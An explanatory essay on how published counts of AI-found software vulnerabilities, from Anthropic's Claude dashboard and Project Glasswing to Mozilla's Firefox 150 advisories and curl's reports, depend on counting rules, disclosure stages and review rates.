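# Counts and Partner Reports as Evidence of What Frontier AI Can Do

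## Capability claims that rest on counts

Companies that build AI models often show what a new model can do by publishing a count of software flaws found, bugs fixed or mathematical problems solved. The size of the count depends on what the company treats as one item and at what stage it starts counting. For example, Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for security flaws in open-source software. On the public dashboard for that search, Anthropic (2026) reported that, as of 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings and maintainers had patched 629 flaws.

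Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. The 37,966 are candidates, which the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. The 629 are flaws that Anthropic reported and that, as far as it knows, maintainers then fixed. Neither figure is the number of real security flaws the models found, which is probably what most readers want to know. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a little under 2%, but this isn't a success rate, because most of the candidates haven't been reviewed and a flaw that Anthropic reported in October may simply not have been fixed yet.

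### From a bug to a public record

A bug is a mistake in software that makes it misbehave. It is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to break a security rule, for instance to read another user's files or knock a server offline. An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that uses the vulnerability to do this. A patch is a code change that fixes the bug, and the maintainer, who may be a company team or one volunteer, decides whether to accept it.

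For 27 years OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, mishandled a certain kind of malformed network packet, and anyone could crash a machine running it by sending a few of them. Anthropic chose this flaw as a leading example of what its new model could find. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, traced what appears to be the repair in OpenBSD's public code in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The change adds a short check that makes the system ignore the bad packets, and the lines around it date from the 1990s and 2000s. OpenBSD's list of corrections labels the patch a "reliability fix", so a count of only the entries marked as security fixes would leave it out.

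Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a count of flaws measures only the first. Willison quotes Anthropic on an experiment using flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, did so 181 times when Anthropic re-ran the experiment. Both models worked from the same flaws, so a count of flaws would have shown no difference between them.

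People who find the same flaw may describe it differently, so Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gives each record a unique identifier. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, this lets different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability. An authorised body, called a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), assigns the identifier and writes the description. The MITRE Corporation runs the programme, and CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerabilities & Exposures (CVE)* puts the number of CNAs at more than 450. Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle are CNAs for their own products, so the company responsible for a flaw often writes its record.

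GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, is also a CNA. It offers maintainers a second kind of notice, the GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA). GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE* explains that a maintainer who publishes an advisory can request a CVE number with it but doesn't have to. A finding may therefore have a CVE number, an advisory, both or neither, and Anthropic notes on its dashboard that some maintainers ship a fix without announcing anything. The CVE catalogue works well for naming flaws, but a count of its records will miss some, and adding CVE records to advisories will count some twice.

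### Coordinated disclosure

Publishing a flaw before a patch exists would reveal it to attackers. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fixed time for repair, customarily 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software from Google and other companies, has since 2021 allowed 90 days for the repair and another 30 for users to install the patch, as Silvanovich (2026) recounts in *Policy and Disclosure*.

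These limits are now shrinking. Silvanovich announced on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days immediately, and that it would publish after 60 days starting in February 2027 and after 30 days starting in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set new limits for reports made from 1 January 2027, cutting the company's own 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Both organisations give much the same reason, which is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so keeping quiet protects users for less time than it did. Silvanovich adds that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year.

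Because of the delay, published flaws trail discoveries by months. The change of rules will also affect the counts, because reports from late 2026 keep their 90-day deadline and will come due in early 2027, at about the same time as newer reports with a 30-day deadline. Publications may cluster then without any change in the models. Deadlines can also be extended. Anthropic said in November that some serious flaws had passed 90 days unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30.

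Human capacity also limits the number of flaws reported. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large volume of findings. That seems right, but it means that a slow month for reports may be due to tired maintainers rather than any limit in Claude's abilities.

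### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including at least one in every major operating system and browser. The company expected others to have similar abilities before long and wanted defenders to have them first.

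Anthropic did that through Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

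Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic had loosened this rule and would let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, within the norms of responsible disclosure. On 22 May the company published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave a first total of more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities for the roughly 50 partners.

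On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the programme, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were also getting access. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program, a wider scheme for vetted security professionals. That tier has the fewest safeguards.

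The figures of 37,966 and 629 come from Anthropic's separate effort to scan open-source software. By May the company had used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 projects. The dashboard also covers other Claude models and goes back to November 2025, five months before Glasswing existed. Six outside security firms check a share of the candidates, and Anthropic sends some others directly to maintainers who ask for them. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that since October the company has also offered OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in.

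The two efforts are easy to confuse. The German news site KIberblick ran the dashboard's total under a headline about Glasswing, although the article itself, *Glasswing* (2026), carefully distinguishes them. It notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. The dashboard doesn't include anything Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly patches.

### Why developers publish counts

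Developers used to rely mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with known answers. A benchmark is much less useful once a model can complete every task in it. According to Anthropic's May update, for example, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep cyberattacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Researchers can still measure how reliably or cheaply a model completes such a test, but the test can't show how much more the model could do. This only partly explains why developers now rely less on benchmarks, because harder ones can still be built. The same update cites two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview outperformed other models.

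Secrecy probably matters more. Anthropic says in the update that it cannot describe its partners' findings in full without putting users at risk, so it offers selected examples and aggregate statistics instead. Access to the model was also restricted, so in April an outside researcher who doubted the claims could not run Mythos Preview to check them.

Flaws in real software also make appealing evidence, because a flaw that nobody knew about cannot have been in the model's training data with its answer attached, and fixing it does some good. Maintainers had also begun to vouch for AI-written reports in general. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, who said that the reports had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Still, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, said in April that people kept asking what exactly the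 model had found. It searched the public records and found 40 CVE records credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly attributed to Glasswing. Anthropic was speaking of thousands at the time. Disclosure delays could account for much of that gap, but in April outsiders could not tell how much.

Anthropic cited the thousands of vulnerabilities in its public case for holding the model back. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but concluded that the caution was justified here. The US Treasury Secretary and the then chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank chief executives to discuss the model's risks, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*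 lists the Bank of England and the European Central Bank among the regulators jointly monitoring the matter, and reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government.

Anthropic, which published the counts, also had financial reasons to want them large. Glasswing's partners are potential customers, and JPMorganChase's security chief, in a statement that ASIS International reproduced, described the programme as a chance to evaluate new AI tools. The June expansion came shortly after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) put close to $1 trillion. The timing doesn't show that the counts influenced any investor.

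### Four questions about any count

A count depends on what is treated as one item. A finding on Anthropic's dashboard concerning FreeBSD, another operating system, has a title that joins two flaws with a plus sign, and it carries two CVE numbers. It is one finding or two vulnerabilities, depending on the counting rule. In November Anthropic lowered three of the dashboard's already published figures, mainly because it had discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. The same difficulty arises in mathematics when a company announces a number of "problems solved" and some are special cases of others.

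Most of the difference between 37,966 and 629 comes from the stage at which each count was made. It can be hard to tell whether a bug has reached even the last stage. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often had to go back and forth with a vendor several times before they agreed on whether a bug was fixed.

A count of the flaws a model found doesn't show how much effort went into finding them. At Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, $100 million would buy four trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Finding a thousand flaws on that budget indicates a different level of capability than finding a thousand in an afternoon, even though the count is the same.

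Claude generates the candidate vulnerabilities, security firms engaged by Anthropic confirm some of them, and maintainers with no particular stake in Anthropic's success decide what to patch. Partners count their own findings. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic credited Glasswing with at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said that more than 33,000 flaws, including those from its own open-source scanning, had so far been rated high or critical. It called the 33,000 figure a likely undercount, because it rested on survey data from only some of the partners, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

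## What counts as one vulnerability

A counting rule determines when two observations are the same vulnerability. Two Glasswing partners using different counting rules could examine the same code and report different totals without either making a mistake.

Different definitions of "one vulnerability" can give very different counts. Suppose a code library has four readers, one for each image format it supports. Each reader copies the picture's title into a small space in memory without checking that it fits, because the developer wrote that code once and pasted it into the other three. Three photo-editing programs each include a copy of the library.

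Counting root causes gives one vulnerability here, the forgotten length check, while counting faulty lines gives four. A company that scans the three programs separately and adds up the results will find twelve. If the maintainer repairs all four readers in one change and publishes one advisory, and the makers of the three programs then each publish their own, there will be one fix and four advisories. Counting crashes gives the largest number, since any image with an overlong title could crash one of the readers and an automated test can produce thousands of such images.

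The model that found the flaw is equally capable in all of these cases. Finding all four faulty readers may show slightly more capability than finding one and stopping, but a text search for the pasted lines would have found the other three.

### Crashes and bugs

Security researchers had this problem with fuzzing long before language models. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. Many inputs may trigger the same bug, so a fuzzer needs an automatic way to discard repeats. AFL, a well-known fuzzer, tracks the route each input takes through the program's code. It counts a crash as "unique" if its route includes a step absent from all earlier crashes, or lacks a step present in all of them. AFL can therefore count one bug as many unique crashes if inputs reach it by different routes.

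Klees and colleagues measured the inflation in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018). They ran AFL and a variant, AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiler-generated names readable. Developers had since fixed most of its bugs, so the researchers built 812 later versions, one for each relevant change to the code, and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on every version. Inputs that stopped crashing the tool at the same change had all been triggering the bug that change fixed. Under AFL's rule, nine bugs produced 57,044 unique crashes, more than 6,000 per bug. Part of the excess comes from adding up many runs, because AFL discards repeats only within a run, but the researchers also saw heavy overcounting within single runs.

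A stricter method compares call stacks, the lists of functions a program was running when it crashed. Using the top three entries of each stack, Klees and colleagues got 595 distinct stacks for the same nine bugs, a great improvement but still about 66 times the true count. The method can also treat different bugs as one. About 16% of the stacks appeared with more than one bug, so a researcher who kept one crash per stack could have discarded a real bug as a repeat. Only two inputs triggered the rarest bug, and their stacks also appeared with other bugs.

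These errors don't cancel out when someone compares two tools. AFLFast produced many more unique crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in the number of bugs found was small and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). A developer that compared two AI models by their distinct crashes could likewise announce a large improvement when the newer model had mostly found more ways to trigger the same bugs.

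The experiment covered one program, so the factor of 6,000 may not apply elsewhere. Even the count of nine depended on judgement. One code change bundled several repairs, and the researchers split it by hand into five. If they had left it whole, they would presumably have counted five bugs rather than nine.

Later researchers have often adopted the stricter method rather than counting bugs. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) rejects AFL's rule because that rule overcounts, and uses stack traces instead. Its table of "bugs found" lists 264 for the fuzzer AFL++ on one program where AFL scored eight, but those 264 distinct traces could easily come from far fewer bugs. *FunFuzz* (2026), which presents a compiler fuzzer that uses a language model, also counts distinct crash fingerprints as "unique" bugs. Their choice is understandable, because the method Klees and colleagues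 used works only after developers have fixed the bugs.

Anthropic's 37,966 candidates include what the company calls distinct crashes, so some of the same uncertainty applies to them. Many titles on Anthropic's public list of disclosed flaws give the place where a crash happened, such as "Heap-buffer-overflow in sha.c:733" (a file name and line number), but the code there may not have caused the crash. One title, for a flaw in the remote-desktop software FreeRDP, gives a location in the code of the testing tool that detected the error, and unrelated bugs could easily show up at that same line.

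### The CVE programme's rule

The CVE catalogue comes closer to counting causes. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a CNA should give separate numbers to flaws that are "independently fixable". An older version, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that a bug passes this test if a developer could write a code change that repairs it alone, even if the developer actually repairs several bugs together.

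In the invented example, a developer could fix the reader for one image format and leave the other three broken, so the library should get four CVE numbers. It shouldn't get twelve, because products vulnerable through shared code must share a number.

Other provisions cover flaws that depend on one another. For example, a program may write past the end of its allotted memory only because an earlier calculation produced a value too large to store. A CNA should treat the two flaws as one vulnerability. If a technical standard leaves developers no safe way to follow it, the CNA must assign a single number, however many products are affected. If there was a safe way and several developers missed it, each vulnerable implementation gets its own number.

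The CVE Program still expects CNAs to use their judgement when deciding how many vulnerabilities to count. A CNA that can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign one number, but a CNA that can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code should assign two. If a fix turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability with a new number or keep using the old one. CNAs can also merge or split records after publication, so the number of CVE records for a past month can change even if nobody has found or fixed anything.

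The programme used to give one number to all flaws of the same type in the same version of a product, under MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), so the four faulty readers would have counted as one. The Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (HSSEDI) proposed the present test in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper for the US Department of Homeland Security. According to the paper, a researcher who published five flaws of the same type in the same product within a day, in separate reports, would get one number for all five under the old rule.

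HSSEDI objected that security specialists had never agreed on what a type was, and that determining the type took a lot of research. It expected the new test to cut the time to assign a number by about 10%. One of its stated aims was to issue numbers faster, because the programme was falling behind newly disclosed flaws. By January 2018 MITRE's published rules included the new test. A chart of CVE records per year that spans the change combines counts made under two different rules, so part of any increase may come from the rule change.

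### Abstraction bias

Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Security Foundation both maintained large vulnerability databases. In *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), they coined the term "abstraction bias" for the effect of a database's counting rule on its totals. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier, while another gives each its own. They considered this the most common source of trouble in vulnerability statistics, because analysts rarely knew that databases counted differently. They also noticed companies disclosing one vulnerability several times because it affected several products that bundled the same component, which is how the invented example reached twelve.

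Christey and Martin also describe a researcher who, in August 2008, used a crude but effective method to look for one kind of flaw and single-handedly caused a spike in the records for it, even though the software hadn't become worse. An AI company that uses a model to search a thousand projects for flaws will have the same effect on a larger scale. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, adds that a count of fixed vulnerabilities isn't a count of all vulnerabilities, since nobody knows how many there were to begin with.

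The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how far a project's own practice can raise the count. According to the Linux kernel project's *CVEs*, its team is deliberately cautious and gives a CVE number to "any bugfix that they identify" as potentially relevant to security, because almost any bug so deep in a system might be exploitable, and developers often can't tell whether it is when they fix it. The team normally assigns a number only once a fix has reached a stable version of the kernel, and it tracks the record by the code change that contained the fix.

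In practice, the kernel team counts fixes. The CVE Program advises CNAs to number vulnerabilities rather than fixes, whether or not a fix exists. The two methods give the same count if each vulnerability needs exactly one fix, but the Linux kernel project notes that solving a problem often takes many changes, and it would ideally like each change to have its own number. The project also warns users that many of its CVE records won't be relevant to their systems, so treating each record as a separate danger would go against its advice.

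A model that found a hundred memory bugs in the kernel might therefore add about a hundred CVE records. If Mozilla's staff used the same model to find a hundred similar bugs in Firefox, they might add two or three.

### The Firefox 150 figures

Under Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle/Security Advisories*, a public guide to writing its advisories, each bug normally gets its own CVE number. The exception is memory-corruption bugs found by Mozilla's developers, its fuzzing team or longtime community members, which Mozilla lists together under one number, called a rollup CVE. Security bugs that outsiders report get their own entries if they affected a released version. Rollups don't fit well with the test of independent fixability, but CNAs don't have to follow that recommendation.

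Mozilla released Firefox 150 on 21 April 2026 and announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the bugs fixed in it. The release's security advisory listed about 40 CVE records, three of which credited Anthropic researchers using Claude. Two weeks later, Mozilla explained the mismatch in an engineering post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. By then six counts were in circulation, and they measured different things.

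| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3 | CVE records in the Firefox 150 advisory that credit Anthropic researchers using Claude |
| 41 | CVE records in the original run of the advisory: 38 individual records and 3 rollups |
| 43 | The records in a later copy of the same advisory |
| 271 | Bugs fixed in Firefox 150 that Mozilla attributes to Mythos Preview |
| 316 | Bugs in the three rollups, whatever method found them |
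| 423 | Security bugs that Mozilla fixed in all its April releases |

The 271 bugs are in the advisory's three rollup records, which cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. Mozilla explains the excess by saying that its security team also looks for bugs by fuzzing, by hand and with other AI models, so about 45 of the 316 must have come from those sources. Mythos Preview does not appear in the advisory because the rollup records list Mozilla's own engineers and its fuzzing team as the reporters.

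The advisory has three rollups because Mozilla sorts the bugs by which versions of its software they affect. One rollup in the advisory from Mozilla (2026) covers bugs that affected only the newest versions of Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. Another covers bugs that also affected one older, long-supported line of Firefox, and the third covers bugs that affected two such lines. By August Mozilla was supporting an additional long-supported line, and the Firefox 154 advisory from Mozilla (2026) has four rollups. The number of rollups therefore depends on Mozilla's support policy and does not measure how many bugs anyone found.

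The three records that credit Anthropic are for bugs that are not among the 271. Anthropic's researchers had found these bugs with Claude and sent them to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Mozilla gave each one its own number, as it usually does for bugs reported from outside.

The remaining 35 individual records credit other people. Together with the three from Anthropic and the three rollups, they make 41 records, numbered consecutively from CVE-2026-6746 to CVE-2026-6786. The later copy has two more records with much higher numbers, both crediting Mozilla's fuzzing team. Mozilla seems to have added them after the release.

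The 423 fixes cover all of April and consist of the 271, 41 bugs that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found internally. (The 41 outside reports are not the same as the 41 CVE records; the numbers seem to match by coincidence.) Mozilla divides the 111 roughly into thirds: bugs that Mythos Preview found but that Mozilla fixed in releases other than Firefox 150, bugs that other models found, and bugs found with other techniques such as fuzzing. If the thirds are about equal, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs, and Mozilla could just as honestly have announced that number instead of 271.

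The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities had CVE numbers but shared them, and Mozilla later graded 180 of the 271 as high severity. Before Mozilla described the bugs, some readers understandably drew the wrong conclusion. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that only three of the CVE records credited Claude, and inferred that many of the 271 were likely minor or didn't qualify for a public CVE. Those three records were unrelated to the 271.

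The guess failed because, under Mozilla's rule, the number of records depends heavily on who reports a bug. If Anthropic had run the same model on the same code and sent Mozilla the same 271 bugs, Mozilla's guide would have called for 271 separate entries. Mozilla ran the model itself, so it grouped them into three rollup entries. Mozilla adds that some browser makers don't create CVE numbers for bugs they find internally. At one of those companies, the same work would have produced no records. A search of the catalogue by credit, like VulnCheck's in April, can't find bugs in rollups like these.

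The figure of 271 is much more informative than the figure of three, but it also depends on a counting rule. Mozilla counts entries in its bug-tracking system. Its engineering post mentions removing duplicates of known issues but doesn't explain when two similar reports become one entry. The post describes a 20-year-old flaw in XSLT, a language for transforming documents, as one of several serious issues involving XSLT. Those could be separate mistakes or repetitions of one mistake, and an outsider who knew only the total couldn't tell which.

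Mozilla's rollups have since become broader. The Firefox 152 advisory (Mozilla, 2026) still has a rollup titled "Memory safety bugs". The Firefox 154 advisory has one titled "Internally found bugs", and its description allows for other security-relevant defects as well as memory corruption. A bug that would have had its own record in the spring might therefore have gone into a rollup by August, though the later advisory still has some individual records from Mozilla's fuzzing team. Anyone comparing the number of Firefox CVE records across 2026 should first check whether bugs have moved into rollups.

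### Findings with more than one number

Anthropic's list contains the opposite case, in which there are more CVE numbers than findings. The clearest example is the FreeBSD finding with two numbers. *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* describes two bugs in different files, each with its own suggested fix. FreeBSD's developers introduced them about nine months apart in 2019. The bugs were probably reported to FreeBSD together because an attacker could combine them to turn an ordinary account into full control of the machine. The opening of that report, which Anthropic reproduces, describes them as two vulnerabilities.

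By the CVE Program's test there are clearly two vulnerabilities, since a developer could fix either without touching the other. Anthropic's finding seems to correspond to the report, or to the attack it demonstrates. Counting corrections would give an even larger number. FreeBSD maintains several versions of its system at once, so its security advisory for just one of the two bugs lists corrections to seven branches of its code (FreeBSD, 2026).

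Three more findings on Anthropic's list have two CVE numbers each, but their titles describe only one flaw. One is the FreeRDP finding whose title gives a location in the testing tool. Two bugs may have crashed at the same place and looked like one until the maintainers examined them, as happened with some of the call stacks in cxxfilt. Or the second number could cover something the first fix missed.

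FreeRDP also shows how hard it can be to match advisories, findings and CVE numbers to one another. Three GitHub advisories for the program each list the same three findings, which have four CVE numbers between them. Counting every pairing of an advisory with a finding would give nine.

On the dashboard, Anthropic reports a headline figure of 733 "advisories", made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. A flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL has one of each and is counted twice, so the 733 is best read as a count of documents.

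The same flaw can also appear in more than one organisation's results. Anthropic lists CVE-2026-6772, a flaw in the security library NSS, as a finding by Claude. It is also among the 41 records for Firefox 150, where Mozilla credits a reporter with no stated connection to Anthropic. The reporter may have been working on Anthropic's behalf, or two parties may have found the flaw independently, in which case both are entitled to count it. Glasswing's partners use many of the same open-source libraries, so Anthropic's total of 129,000 for the programme may count some flaws more than once unless someone has checked the partners' lists for duplicates.

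## The stages between a candidate flaw and a fix

Even if everyone used the same counting rule, a total would depend on the stage each finding had reached at the time of the count. Anthropic's figures, for example, include 37,966 candidates and 629 patched flaws.

### From candidate to advisory

One finding that went through every stage was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Claude Mythos Preview reported the flaw and built an exploit that could forge certificates, the credentials a website uses to prove its identity. With a forged certificate, an attacker could have put up a fake bank site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers had patched the flaw, and it had a CVE number, by the time Anthropic described it in its May update.

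An outside security firm tries to reproduce each candidate flaw it receives, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without that review. After that, progress depends mainly on the maintainer. Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged once the maintainer responds, and as patched once a fix comes out, even if the maintainer never replied. The maintainer also decides whether to publish an advisory.

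The table shows how many findings had reached each stage on three dates. The May and November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck that gives figures for only some of the stages.

| Stage | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
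| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | – | 6,009 |
| True-positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Reported after review | 467 | – | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without review | 1,129 | – | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Advisories | 88 | 462 | 733 |

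The May and November columns are not strictly comparable. In May the dashboard covered only Mythos Preview, but by November it also covered other Claude models. All 88 advisories in the May count were for flaws that maintainers had patched. The 733 in the November count include every CVE record and GitHub advisory for any finding that Anthropic tracks publicly, patched or not, and some flaws are counted twice.

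The stages are easy to mix up. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 candidates, an average of at most 23 per project, and 281 projects had received reports by then. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives 281 as the number of projects in which the candidates were found, which would make the average about 82.

The number of candidates rose by about 3,100 between May and early September, and then by about 11,800 in the next two months. The dashboard doesn't give the amount of code scanned, so the faster growth could reflect better models, more scanning or both. Reviewers didn't keep up. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November there were roughly 9,000 more candidates but only a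 few hundred more reviews.

### What the true-positive rate covers

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and rejected 367 of them, which gives Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2%. But as KIberblick points out, the rate covers just 17% of all candidates. That 17% isn't a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings rated high or critical.

The May figures show how strong that preference was. Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had examined 1,752 of those, or 28%. They had examined 1,900 candidates in all, including only about 148 of the other 16,817, or less than 1%. About 139 of those 148 turned out to be real, but the sample is small and Anthropic's update doesn't explain how it chose them. The preference may have weakened since. Among 1,868 reviewed findings whose ratings Anthropic compared in November,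 Claude had rated 77% high or critical, compared with 92% of the reviewed candidates in May.

According to Help Net Security, the software supply chain company Echo also doubted that the 1,900 were a random draw and warned that the rate might describe only the best candidates. That could happen even among candidates with the same severity rating, because some are much easier to confirm than others. A crash reported with the input that triggers it is quick to reproduce, while a subtle mistake in how a program checks permissions can take far longer to confirm. If reviewers take the quick ones first, the rate will go up, though there is no direct evidence that they do.

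The confirmation rate has gone up. If the May and November snapshots are similar enough to subtract one from the other, the firms confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 candidates they reviewed in between, or 95.7%. Claude may have become more accurate, but Anthropic may also have filtered the candidates better before passing them on, or passed on more of the promising ones. The dashboard would look the same in each case.

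In May, Anthropic used the reviews to estimate how many serious flaws it had found. Reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the 1,752 candidates they examined as both real and high or critical in severity. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 candidates in the group, which gave nearly 3,900. This seems reasonable as a rough estimate because reviewers had examined more than a quarter of the group. It would be much riskier to apply the 94.2% to all 37,966 candidates and estimate about 35,800 real flaws.

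Without an assumption about the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, the total number of real flaws could be anywhere from 6,009 to 37,599. Neither extreme is plausible, because the unreviewed candidates would have to be all false or all real. Guessing that half are real gives about 21,800, but there is no reason to prefer that to 15,000 or 30,000. The range also depends on the firms' verdicts being correct, and Anthropic warns that a firm may sometimes have accepted or rejected a finding in error.

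A finding can count as a true positive without leading to a fix. Anthropic counts as true positives real bugs that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the program rarely reaches the faulty code. It does this because the verdicts come from the firms, and Anthropic learns only later what the maintainer thinks. The resulting count is a mostly fair measure of the model, since recognising a bug usually takes the same skill whether or not someone else had already reported it, but it overstates how much safer the software has become.

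An early test of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's newer scanning service, illustrates how much the definition matters. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), security testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical. One was invalid, and 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings. The dashboard's definition counts those duplicates as true positives, which gives a rate of 99%, but only 85 findings (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure.

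### Reports that skip the review

Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November, 3,225 (63%) had not gone through outside review. The 94.2% figure doesn't apply to these reports, which may contain false positives, according to the dashboard. In May, Anthropic labelled all such reports as sent at the maintainers' request. That label has since disappeared, and the dashboard now lists a request as only one of the reasons for sending a report directly.

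OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, periodically scans enrolled projects and sends their maintainers only unreviewed reports. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings, so the service leaves the checking to the maintainers. In return, they get reports sooner and can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. Unreviewed findings have no mandatory 90-day deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates a finding through its usual process. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

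Some maintainers like the arrangement. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He explained that an engineer can easily verify a report at once if it includes a working exploit.

### Two batches of reports to curl

The most detailed public account from a maintainer comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl. Curl is a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions and has more than 20 billion installations. It is unusually well checked. By May, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over about eight to ten months.

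In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a report he received on 6 May from someone else who had run Mythos Preview on curl's code. The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing because the AI had confirmed them itself. Under the definitions used for Anthropic's dashboard, they were still candidates.

curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives, which described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and these contained hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, though he allowed that it might do better on other code.

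Curl had more flaws than the one that was confirmed. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a later release fixed 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, found through a community effort after the Mythos report.

The second batch was much larger. curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October, and on 5 November its maintainers received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one of them medium and the rest low. It had also found 23 ordinary bugs, which curl's team set aside for later.

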